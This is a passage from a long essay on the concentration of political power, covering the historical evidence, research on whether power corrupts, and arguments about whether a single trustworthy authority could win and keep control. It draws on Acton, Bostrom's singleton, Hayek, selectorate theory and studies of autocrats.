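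The political scientist Victoria Hui gives less weight to geography than either account. For centuries before 221 BC, China was divided among competing states, much as Europe was later. In her chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007) and an earlier book, she attributes Qin's victory to reforms and ruthless strategy. Qin's government taxed and conscripted peasants directly, and its envoys used bribes and threats to break up alliances against it. European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold offices, which weakened them in the long run. If Hui is right, China could have stayed divided, and a European ruler with Qin's methods might have come closer to uniting Europe.

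Her explanation works best for the first unification and Scheidel's for the later ones. One clever campaign can create an empire, but it is unlikely to explain why China reunited so many times over the next two thousand years. Later rulers could also copy the Qin model of administration, so geography may not be the whole explanation.

Ordinary Europeans had little power even though Europe was divided into many states. A serf in a small principality might live his whole life under one lord, with no legal right to leave. But the division did let some people escape their rulers. When Louis XIV outlawed French Protestantism in 1685, well over 100,000 Huguenots fled to the Netherlands, England, Prussia and elsewhere.

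### Trend, cycle and circumstance

Power has concentrated over the long run, as measured by the number of independent political units. Carneiro estimated in 1978 that there were about 600,000 of them in 1000 BC, when most were single villages, and fewer than 200 in his own day. The early figure is little more than an informed guess, but the number fell under any plausible estimate. The trend has reversed at times. The break-up of colonial empires and the Soviet Union helped to raise the membership of the United Nations from 51 states in 1945 to 193. According to Boehm, hierarchy within countries grew for more than five thousand years, until democracies partly reversed it over the last few centuries.

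Chinese dynasties and North American towns rose and fell roughly in cycles, but at irregular intervals, and similar societies took different paths. The record best fits a tendency towards larger and more hierarchical units, with the strength of that tendency depending above all on how easily people can leave, how easily rulers can tax them and whether rivals can combine.

The worldwide trend is also weaker evidence about individual societies than it appears. The small independent settlements in the house data disappear from the sample about 6,500 years after farming began, because larger societies had displaced or absorbed them. Suppose 99 out of 100 villages would stay equal if left alone, and the last one becomes a conquering state. After a few centuries all 100 may have a king, even though power had no tendency to concentrate in 99 of them. For a villager, the result is much the same as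 if a local chief had taken power, but a safeguard that only restrained local chiefs would not have prevented the conquest.

The surviving evidence exaggerates the trend further. Kings built in stone, kept archives and paid people to praise them, while villages that drove out bullies left mostly post-holes and broken pots. The stateless societies that anthropologists could visit may have been unusually good at avoiding rulers, because they had survived alongside states for centuries, often in places that were hard to reach. States are not independent cases, because neighbours copied, conquered or armed against one another. By Boehm's count, only six early civilisations grew out of chiefdoms, which is a small sample for inferring a law.

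Every empire in the record had outsiders, whether nomads, rival kings or farmers beyond the frontier. Some of these outsiders took in refugees, and some eventually brought the empire down. No government has ruled the whole world, so there is no direct historical evidence about how long one would last.

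## Whether holding power corrupts people

Many rulers in history behaved cruelly, and historians disagree about whether to blame their characters or their offices. The most famous remark on the subject comes from a private letter about medieval popes, which Lord Acton, a liberal Catholic historian, wrote in 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman. Creighton had published two more volumes of his history of the papacy, and Acton had reviewed them for the journal Creighton edited. According to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*, Acton called his review "the work of an enemy".

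### What Acton claimed

Acton argued in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887) that if historians presume anything about popes and kings, they should presume wrongdoing, and more strongly the greater their power, because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was replying to Creighton, who thought that historians should not look down on people in authority from a position of moral comfort. Creighton had also described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton could not understand how anyone could write this of the men who founded and ran the Inquisition, with its own courts, officials and torture chambers.

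Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The words "tends to", which people often leave out when they quote him, allow for exceptions in the first half of the remark but not in the second. His next sentence, which is less well known, adds that great men are almost always bad even when they have only influence, and worse still once authority has corrupted them. He was therefore claiming both that bad people become powerful and that power makes people worse. His examples, such as Elizabeth I's supposed request that a gaoler murder Mary, Queen of Scots, fit both claims equally well.

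The historian Herbert Butterfield argued in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931, reproduced online by Eliohs) that Acton's remark could excuse a bad pope as easily as condemn him, because if office corrupts people, some of the blame belongs to the office. Acton used the remark only to argue against making allowances for the powerful. Butterfield's reading is more worrying for anyone designing institutions, because it implies that choosing better popes would not help much.

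### Four possible mechanisms

At least four different processes could make powerful people behave worse:

- **Changed motives.** Power may alter what people want. A councillor who stood for election to get flood defences built may come to care more about her title and her official car.
- **Impunity.** Power may remove the penalties that restrained desires people already had. A man who always wanted to take bribes can start once he appoints the auditors. Acton thought historians had to judge rulers severely partly because no court could.
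- **Flattery and lost information.** Subordinates may stop telling the truth. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to please their superiors and reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost twice the real one. The state then took grain from villages as if the reports were true, which contributed to a catastrophic famine.
- **Self-justification.** People who profit from power may persuade themselves that they deserve to.

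An honest ruler is not tempted by impunity, but can still cause a famine if nobody dares to report a bad harvest. Audits can reduce theft without improving anyone's character, but they do little to stop a ruler who sincerely believes the treasury is his.

Some evidence supports the last two mechanisms separately from the others. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed senior managers and directors of American companies. Chief executives whose colleagues flattered them more had a higher opinion of their own judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. Vain executives may attract more flattery, so the survey cannot fully establish whether the flattery or the vanity came first.

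*Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a collection of research summaries, describes an experiment on self-justification by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval (2012). They asked people which ways of dividing money were fair, had them divide real money in a game a week later, and then asked again. Many changed their answers to better match how they had just divided the money. The shift was greatest among the more selfish people and those whose role in the game gave them more bargaining power.

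### Why comparing rulers with other people is not enough

If one person in ten is dishonest, and dishonest people are three times as likely as honest ones to go into politics, a quarter of politicians will be dishonest even if office never changes anyone. A survey would find dishonesty two and a half times as common among politicians as among the public, but this would not show whether power had corrupted them.

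The same difficulty affects studies of business. Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* describes a German study which found that 76 prisoners convicted of serious white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who were not in prison. This suggests that character matters among people who have had power, but the prisoners may have been narcissists long before they gained it.

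Researchers can avoid the problem if chance decides who receives power. Experimenters can assign power by drawing lots, and the results of very close elections are nearly random. But Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, object that psychologists often ask volunteers to imagine or remember having power instead of giving them any. Volunteers may then behave differently than they would with real power, and they may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

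### Managers, bosses and leaders in the laboratory

*Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), by the psychologist David Kipnis, reported one of the first experiments to give people something closer to real power. Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Half could raise or cut workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while the others could only persuade them. Kipnis had prepared the workers' output in advance, so every manager saw the same performance.

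Managers with formal powers tried to influence the workers more often than managers without them, and rated their work lower. They also tended to attribute the workers' efforts to their own control, and were less interested in meeting them. These differences look like self-justification, since a manager who thinks that workers perform only under pressure has a reason to keep applying it. But with 14 people in each group, a few unusual managers could have strongly affected the results.

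Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed more broadly that powerful people have more rewards and freedom, so they feel better, notice opportunities, think less deliberately and act on impulse. Powerless people, in their theory, face more threats and punishments, so they hold back. Acting more freely could mean rescuing a stranger or groping a colleague, depending on what the person already wanted to do, so the theory does not imply that power makes people bad.

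Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found such a pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity, meaning how important it was to them to have traits such as being fair and caring. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, and others about an ordinary day. Everyone then took points from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. If this result is reliable, power corrupts some people and improves others.

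Power may corrupt some people partly by making them feel entitled. Mead and colleagues (2018) compared people who received control over a group task with people who shared control equally. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, having power increased the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism, particularly in people who wanted power most. Mead and colleagues had also considered whether power corrupts by raising self-esteem, but Kipnis and later researchers had found that actual power did not raise it.

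### An experiment with real money

A stronger test comes from Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, who gave Swiss business students control over other people's earnings. In the first experiment, they chose 162 of 478 students at random to be leaders. Each leader started with 220 points, worth real money, and a leader's single follower started with 190. The leader could:

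- leave the amounts as they were;
- give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20;
- take 50 more points at a cost of 60 to the follower.

Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take 150 points while their followers lost a total of 180. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the losses. The leaders were anonymous, and the followers could do nothing about the decision. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the harmful options.

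| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

More power clearly led to more abuse. Whether it changed the leaders' motives is harder to say. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction roughly as

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *θ* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting money, *x* is how much he favours himself, *l* is what he gains per unit of *x*, *n* is the highest *x* that others consider acceptable, and *θ* (theta) is the guilt he feels for each unit above *n*. He breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *θ*. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces *θ*, so a powerful leader feels less guilt about the same act.

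But the leaders may have felt as much guilt as before and faced a bigger temptation. If breaking the norm causes a leader guilt worth 80 points, however much he takes, he will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in his motives. Extra followers also spread the damage, which a leader might find easier to excuse. A single follower lost 60 points when the leader took 50, but each of three followers lost only 20. The experiment therefore shows that people with more power abuse it more often, but not whether power changed their motives or only gave them larger opportunities.

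In the second, longer experiment, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do before anyone knew who would lead, and only 3% chose the harmful option. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. In the first stage, each leader had one follower. Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 leaders two more followers in the second stage and a more profitable harmful option in the third. The other 96 kept the power they had started with.

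Among leaders who had originally rejected the harmful option, 53% of those with constant power used it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 81% of those who gained power. As leaders gained power, the estimated chance that they would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%. For leaders who held the same unchecked power for all 15 rounds, it stayed at 13–15%. Their behaviour did not get worse during the experiment, but a laboratory session is too short to rule out slower changes.

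Leaders who had scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but their honesty did not measurably protect them from becoming more selfish as they gained power. This conflicts with DeCelles and colleagues' result, although the two studies measured different traits. Bendahan and colleagues' evidence seems stronger, because their leaders controlled other people's money rather than just remembering being powerful. The effect of extra power was also more than twice as large for leaders with high testosterone as for those with low testosterone. Men had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so the hormone's effect is hard to separate from other differences between the sexes, even though the analysis adjusted for sex.

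### Failed replications

The Stanford prison experiment is better known than any of these studies, but its evidence is much weaker. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had young men play guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that so few participants could not represent the full range of human personality, and that power does not corrupt everyone equally. Thibault Le Texier, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), used Zimbardo's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards, so the guards' cruelty may have come from obedience as much as from power.

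A well-known result from studies that ask people to remember having power has not replicated well. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had first remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a large 2016 project at many universities found no evidence for this effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the study in person and online, and their combined result was also compatible with no effect.

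Related findings have also replicated poorly. A 2025 replication with 265 people, listed in FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, found no significant difference between people in powerful and powerless conditions. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (2009) reported that power makes people act more boldly, as Keltner and colleagues' theory predicts. According to FORRT's entry on the study, a later attempt did not reproduce that result, though it partly reproduced another on stereotyping.

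Part of the problem may be that remembering power does not make people feel powerful. In two of the three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual methods did not change participants' sense of power. Lammers and colleagues, who defend the method, argue that it works when people can easily recall a powerful moment, and how easily they can do so may vary between populations. That could explain some failures, but it also means that the task measures how much power people have had before. These replications therefore cast more doubt on DeCelles and colleagues' experiment than on those of Kipnis or Bendahan and colleagues, in which people made decisions about others.

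### What the combined studies show

The largest meta-analysis on the effects of power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, combines results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and supports Keltner and colleagues' theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, better moods and less restrained behaviour, and these links were stronger than those between powerlessness and caution. Power seemed to affect behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thoughts.

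In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey concludes that power magnifies the traits people already have. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment. These averages alone do not establish his conclusion, because power may make the same people do more of both. A proper test has to measure people's character before giving them power. DeCelles, Bendahan and their colleagues did this and got conflicting results.

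Some of the links may also run the other way, since cheerful and assertive people may feel more powerful or win more promotions. In a Chinese meta-analysis of 245 samples, Wei and Jiao (2025) separated the power people held from the power they felt. Holding power made people feel powerful, which led to bolder behaviour, but its direct effect was to make them more restrained. This may be because holding office brings duties and scrutiny that feeling powerful does not.

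On average, studies of unethical behaviour support Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with higher status (more respect from others) behaved more ethically. Someone who cheats can lose other people's respect but still keep control over things like salaries.

In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that the average effect of power on helpful behaviour was close to zero. Most of the results came from studies that asked people to remember having power, but 29 came from experiments that gave people a position or role, and those showed no clear effect either.

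The effect of power depended on whether others could see the behaviour. When they could, power made people more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, which would make the average powerful person more helpful than about 77% of powerless people. When nobody could see it, powerful people were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, though this was not quite statistically significant. The exact sizes are doubtful because the two estimates are based on only 10 and 13 results, and some of the printed margins of error do not match the results beside them. The contrast still suggests that power does not make people care less about their reputation, and that they behave worse mainly when it is safe.

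*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) points the other way. In its experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm at the expense of their reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful also gave away more when giving anonymously. This is only a correlation, and generous people may feel more powerful for other reasons. But the experiments make it hard to claim that power usually makes people indifferent to others.

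### Politicians who barely won

Close elections let researchers study real office, where the stakes are much larger. If a candidate wins by a few hundred votes out of several hundred thousand, luck probably decided it, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar people on average. India has required parliamentary candidates to declare their assets since 2003. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, 2014) compares winners with runners-up who stood again at the next election and so had to declare their assets twice.

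Winners' assets grew by 3–5 percentage points a year more than those of runners-up. If a runner-up's wealth grows by 10% a year, a winner who started equally rich and gained four points more a year would be about 20% richer after five years. The gain came from winners who became ministers, whose assets grew by 13–29 points a year more than those of candidates who lost. Close elections do not determine who becomes a minister, so some of this larger gap may arise because ministers were unusually ambitious or well connected.

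Comparing winning and losing candidates isolates the effect of winning on wealth, but not on character, because a candidate who intended to take bribes from the start could do so only if he won. Politicians may also have found legal ways to profit, or hidden their bribes, in which case the figures are too low. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that among British candidates from the 1950s and 1960s, Conservatives who narrowly won a seat died roughly twice as rich as those who narrowly lost, largely because MPs could legally take paid positions with companies. Labour MPs gained no clear financial benefit. Opportunities and norms within each party seem to have mattered more than any general effect of sitting in parliament.

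### Whether rulers get worse with time

If power gradually changes people, the same person should govern worse after ten years than after two. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci tested this on Italian mayors in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017). They compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with those where the mayor narrowly lost. They also used a change in the law that let some mayors serve longer than others. When mayors stayed longer, fewer firms competed for public contracts, towns paid more, and the same local firms won more often.

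This is good evidence that long tenure can do harm, but the mayors may not have become greedier. Mayors need time to learn which contractors will return a favour, and contractors have more reason to invest in a mayor who is likely to stay. An honest mayor might also come to rely on familiar firms without noticing that their prices had risen.

The evidence is less secure for national rulers. In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that countries with long-serving rulers tended to have slower economic growth and worse institutions. But weak institutions make a ruler harder to remove, so they may be a cause of long rule as well as a result.

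### Accountability and absolute power

Accountability reduces abuse in several field studies. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of Brazilian towns that the government had chosen by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their second and final term. The second-term mayors had also been in power longer, but the difference remained after Ferraz and Finan controlled for political experience. Term limits can therefore prevent the harm of long tenure while also removing a reason to behave well in the last term.

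In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken varied accountability in an experiment with more than 600 road-building projects in Indonesian villages. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending fell from about 28% of the cost to about 20%. The officials in both groups were the same sort of people, so impunity must explain part of the theft. But most of the theft continued even when inspection was certain, perhaps because the officials did not expect an auditor's report to lead to punishment.

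None of these politicians had absolute power. Auditors, voters and national courts could hold the mayors to account, and India's ministers could lose their seats. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment were closer to absolute power in one respect, because nobody could overrule or punish them. About a fifth of those with the most power still refused to harm their followers. "Absolute power corrupts absolutely" is therefore false if it means that everyone with unchecked power abuses it at once. But controlling a few hundred points for an afternoon is weak evidence of how people would behave after decades in control of an army, surrounded by people who are afraid to disagree.

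*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examined countries whose leaders died in office from illness or accident, so the timing had little to do with the economy. Economic growth changed noticeably after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after democratic leaders died. This is indirect evidence that unchecked rulers differ a great deal in how they use power, since replacing one autocrat with another would make little difference if absolute power made them all equally bad. It cannot show whether each ruler was better before taking office.

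From 1885, King Leopold II held limited power in Belgium and almost absolute power in the Congo Free State. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who needed ministers and a parliament to pass laws. He ruled the Congo practically as his private property, and no Congolese person had any say in how he governed. His agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people to force others to collect rubber, and the death toll probably ran into the millions. A difference in character cannot explain why one man treated the two countries so differently. Racism and the profits from rubber explain some of it, but he could not have done the same in Belgium even if he had wanted to. Journalists and missionaries eventually publicised the abuses, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament voted to take the territory from him.

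## Whether a trustworthy actor could win control and keep it

The Belgian parliament could take the Congo from Leopold because he did not also control Belgium. Some people nevertheless argue that the world would be safer if a single careful and decent authority controlled everything that matters. They accept that power may concentrate, and want to make sure the right people end up with it.

### The case for one careful authority

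In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It could also contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

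A singleton is attractive mainly because it can solve problems that rivals cannot solve among themselves. Two hostile states might both prefer to disarm, but neither dares to go first. An authority above them could disarm both and punish cheating, much as a police force lets neighbours live without private armies. Bostrom applies this argument to arms races with future weapons, and to a race to colonise space in which competitors would use up resources that everyone could have shared. He also thinks a singleton created in advance could stop one state or group from using a technological breakthrough to harm the rest of humanity.

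The benefits could be very large. If rivalry between great powers carried a 1% chance of global catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be 63%. An authority that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% would reduce this to about 10%. It might also give people time to think about what future they want, which Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should do at length, once it is safe from destruction and before it does anything irreversible. Ord does not propose a single ruler, but such a long reflection is hard to imagine while rivals are racing to act first.

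Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have already grown from bands to states and international organisations. If he is right, careful people who refuse to seek control may only leave it to someone less careful. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument for the proposal, but it depends on the trend continuing further than it ever has.

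A bad singleton would also be much worse than a bad state. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other states may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to more successful neighbours. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would lack these protections, and that better surveillance might let a bad one last indefinitely.

### Four steps that all have to succeed

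The proposal works only if people pick out a trustworthy actor and that actor beats its rivals, stays trustworthy once in control, and hands power on safely. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

If an untrustworthy actor is just as likely to win as a trustworthy one, the other 76% of cases split into two groups. In 30% of all cases, the chosen actor loses, and either the world stays as it was or someone else takes control. In 46%, the chosen actor wins but a bad ruler ends up in control, because the actor was never trustworthy, stopped being trustworthy or left power to the wrong successor. If the chosen actor wins, a bad outcome is therefore almost twice as likely as a good one (46% against 24%).

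The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the steps are probably not independent. Four events that each have a 70% chance can all happen together anywhere from 0% to 70% of the time, depending on how they are related. The combined chance would be higher than 24% if the same trait helped at several steps. For example, a conscientious person may be more likely both to resist temptation and to choose a conscientious successor. The combined chance would be lower if the qualities that help people win control also make them dangerous rulers. If trustworthy actors won only 30% of the time and the other chances stayed the same, it would be about 10%.

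Dividing a plan into many steps can make almost any plan look hopeless. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. Keeping power dispersed also takes several steps, including avoiding war between those who hold it. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore more useful for finding the weakest step than for deciding whether the whole proposal is sensible.

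### Whether selection favours good people

In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) worried that people who thought totalitarian power was dangerous only in bad hands might try to set up such a system early, under good people, to keep bad people from doing so first. He thought the system itself would soon bring bad people to the top.

He gave three reasons why a would-be dictator's supporters tend to come from what he called the worst elements of society. Educated people disagree more about values, so the largest group with shared values will hold cruder ones. The dictator can then add gullible people, who accept a ready-made creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. And people unite more easily in hatred of an enemy than around a positive programme.

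The claim about education is doubtful, because German doctors joined the Nazi party at a much higher rate than the general population. Hayek's argument about promotion is stronger. A totalitarian state has to fill posts in the secret police and the propaganda ministry, and people with scruples either refuse these jobs or do them badly, so readiness to do bad things helps people rise. Suppose 10% of officials are unscrupulous and are twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. After three rounds of promotion they make up 47% of those who remain, and after five rounds 78%.

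Some democracies select leaders much better than this. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) studied more than 200,000 candidates for the Swedish parliament and municipal councils between 1982 and 2010. The Swedish army had tested most men born between 1951 and 1980 at age 18 or 19. On its test of reasoning and problem-solving, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84. That would place the average member of parliament above roughly 80% of Swedish men. Economic models had suggested instead that politics would attract less able people, because able people give up better careers to enter it.

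Elected politicians scored higher than the general population on the reasoning test, and the gap between them and their own siblings was 70% as large. Their parents' incomes and occupations were also close to those of the whole country, so privileged families do not explain the result.

Dal Bó and colleagues measured ability, including a psychologist's rating of leadership potential, but not honesty, which matters because an able tyrant may do more damage than an incompetent one. Their study also covers only Sweden, an unusually stable democracy where candidates need little money and parties have years to observe them. In 2010, 72% of those elected to parliament had previously won seats on municipal councils.

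Hayek's argument and the Swedish results are compatible if selection depends on what a job requires. A Swedish mayor runs schools and care for the elderly, and voters can remove the mayor's party. Someone trying to gain control of the world would probably have to deceive rivals, act in secret and overpower anyone who objected. Hayek's argument seems more relevant to that task, although he supported it with examples from only a few regimes.

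### Whether scruples are a handicap in a contest

A trustworthy contender gives up some effective tactics, such as breaking promises to allies or skipping safety tests. How much this matters depends on how decisive small advantages are, which Hirshleifer's formula represents with an exponent, *m*. Under this formula, a contender whose scruples reduce its strength to 90% of its rival's wins 47% of the time if *m* is 1, and 42% if *m* is 3. Scruples can also help, since people are more willing to ally with a contender that keeps agreements.

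A greater difficulty is that many contenders believe they are the trustworthy one. If five groups each think they alone can safely hold power, at least four are wrong. Each still has a reason to hurry, because it expects disaster if another group wins. They may therefore start the race that a careful authority was supposed to end.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory by someone who works on AI safety, warns that believing the "good guys must win" can lead people to think the end justifies the means. Bostrom recognises that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm when opponents are powerful, but that trying to prevent one can also do harm. A group that lies and breaks laws to win also makes it harder for others to tell whether it was ever trustworthy.

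### What a ruler has to give supporters

Even a ruler whose character never changes has to keep enough supporters to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out in mathematical form selectorate theory, which explains how this need affects policy. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a one-party state it may be the party's members or senior officers.

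Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, or provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, who can either divide it among the winning coalition or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. Ten supporters would prefer to divide the money and take $100 each. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. In a coalition of fifty, each supporter would get $20 worth either way.

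To see what this means for the proposal, suppose a public-spirited ruler competes with a corrupt rival, and each has a budget of 100. The ruler gives the winning coalition 10 in total and spends 90 on public goods. The rival offers the coalition 50 and would spend the remaining 50 on public goods. Each unit of public spending is worth 0.05 to every citizen, including coalition members.

| Size of coalition | Leader | Private payment to each member | Value of public goods to each member | Total for each member |
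|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ruler | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Rival | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5,000 | Ruler | 0.002 | 4.5 | 4.502 |
| 5,000 | Rival | 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.51 |

If a good ruler depends on five backers, those backers gain by switching to a rival who bribes them, even though everyone else in the country loses. With 5,000 backers, the rival's bribes are too small to win them over, and the better ruler stays in power. A good ruler with a small coalition may therefore have to start paying bribes or lose power to someone who will.

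But loyalty can protect the ruler. A rival who promises to reward defectors may drop them after winning, so defectors risk losing their future payments. In the model, a defector's chance of belonging to the new leader's lasting coalition is *W*/*S*, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If any five of 1,000 party members are enough to keep a leader in power, this chance is 0.5%. A backer who expects 2 a year for ten years would then lose by trading that for a single payment of 10.

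The ruler can therefore keep some money back and stay in office. The backers would have the same reason to stay loyal whether a benevolent ruler spent it on hospitals or a greedy one spent it on palaces. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders do better under institutions that discourage public goods, so they have an interest in needing fewer people's support.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that some of its best-known tests omit other influences in a way that biases the results, so effects attributed to coalition size may come from other features of democracy. The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

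*Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, finds that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader holds power, while private rewards make up a growing share of what the government provides. If so, government can get worse with time even if power does not corrupt the ruler's character.

### How dictators lose power

Supporters are often more dangerous to a dictator than the public. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

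- Members of the regime, such as ministers or officers, removed 205.
- Popular uprisings removed 32.
- Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.
- Assassins killed 20.
- Foreign intervention removed 16.

These figures leave out leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or hereditary succession. The pattern has also changed since the Cold War. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that, in an extension of Svolik's data to 2012, the share of autocrats who fell to revolts had risen from 4% to 12%. Coups had become much less common.

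Svolik argues that insiders are a danger to a dictator because no independent authority can make him keep his agreements, so his allies can only threaten to overthrow him. If they act too late, he may gain so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Svolik calls a dictator a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once they cannot. Stalin became an established autocrat and died of a stroke, and only a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein.

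A trustworthy ruler could lose power to less scrupulous colleagues at any time while he was a contested autocrat. If he became an established autocrat, he would be safe from them, but nobody could remove him if he changed or made a terrible mistake. Svolik argues that ruling councils with regular meetings and clear rules can help, because they let allies see when a dictator is taking more than his share of power. But such councils protect a small oligarchy that ordinary people still cannot remove.

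### The record of good autocrats

Admirers of strong leaders often point to Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore while it grew rich, and to Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy. Growth is an incomplete measure of good government, since an economy can grow while the police arrest critics, but growth data are available for many countries and decades.

In their study of leaders who died in office, Jones and Olken also estimated how much a good leader adds to growth, by comparing the five years before each of 57 deaths with the five years after. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, and about 2.1 points in autocracies. Over twenty years, an extra 2.1 points would make an economy about 50% larger. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

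Leaders affected growth most in autocracies without parties or legislatures. But the average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, so placing fewer constraints on a leader increased the possible losses as well as the gains. Jones and Olken also tested whether rulers get worse over their tenure, as Acton's remark might suggest, and found that time in office did not predict how growth changed after a leader's death. This does not fit easily with Melnick and colleagues' findings, though growth is a broader measure than public goods or freedom.

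*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) calls the wide range of results an "autocratic gamble", because growth differs more among autocracies than among democracies. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), William Easterly doubts that individual leaders' characters explain the range. If they did, growth should be fairly steady under each autocrat and differ mainly between autocrats. In his data, growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, and high growth usually falls back towards the average. He also finds no robust difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies. In later work, Easterly and Pennings found that leaders outside democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth.

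Easterly suggests that people overrate autocrats partly because they confuse the chance that a booming country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy will boom. If ten out of 100 autocracies boom and two out of 100 democracies do, autocracies account for ten of the twelve booms, or 83%, yet an autocracy has only a 10% chance of booming. The blog post *Against Benevolent Dictators* (2019) quotes a study by Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali of 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found that autocrats presided over unusually high growth only as often as chance would predict, but over unusually low growth more often than chance would predict.

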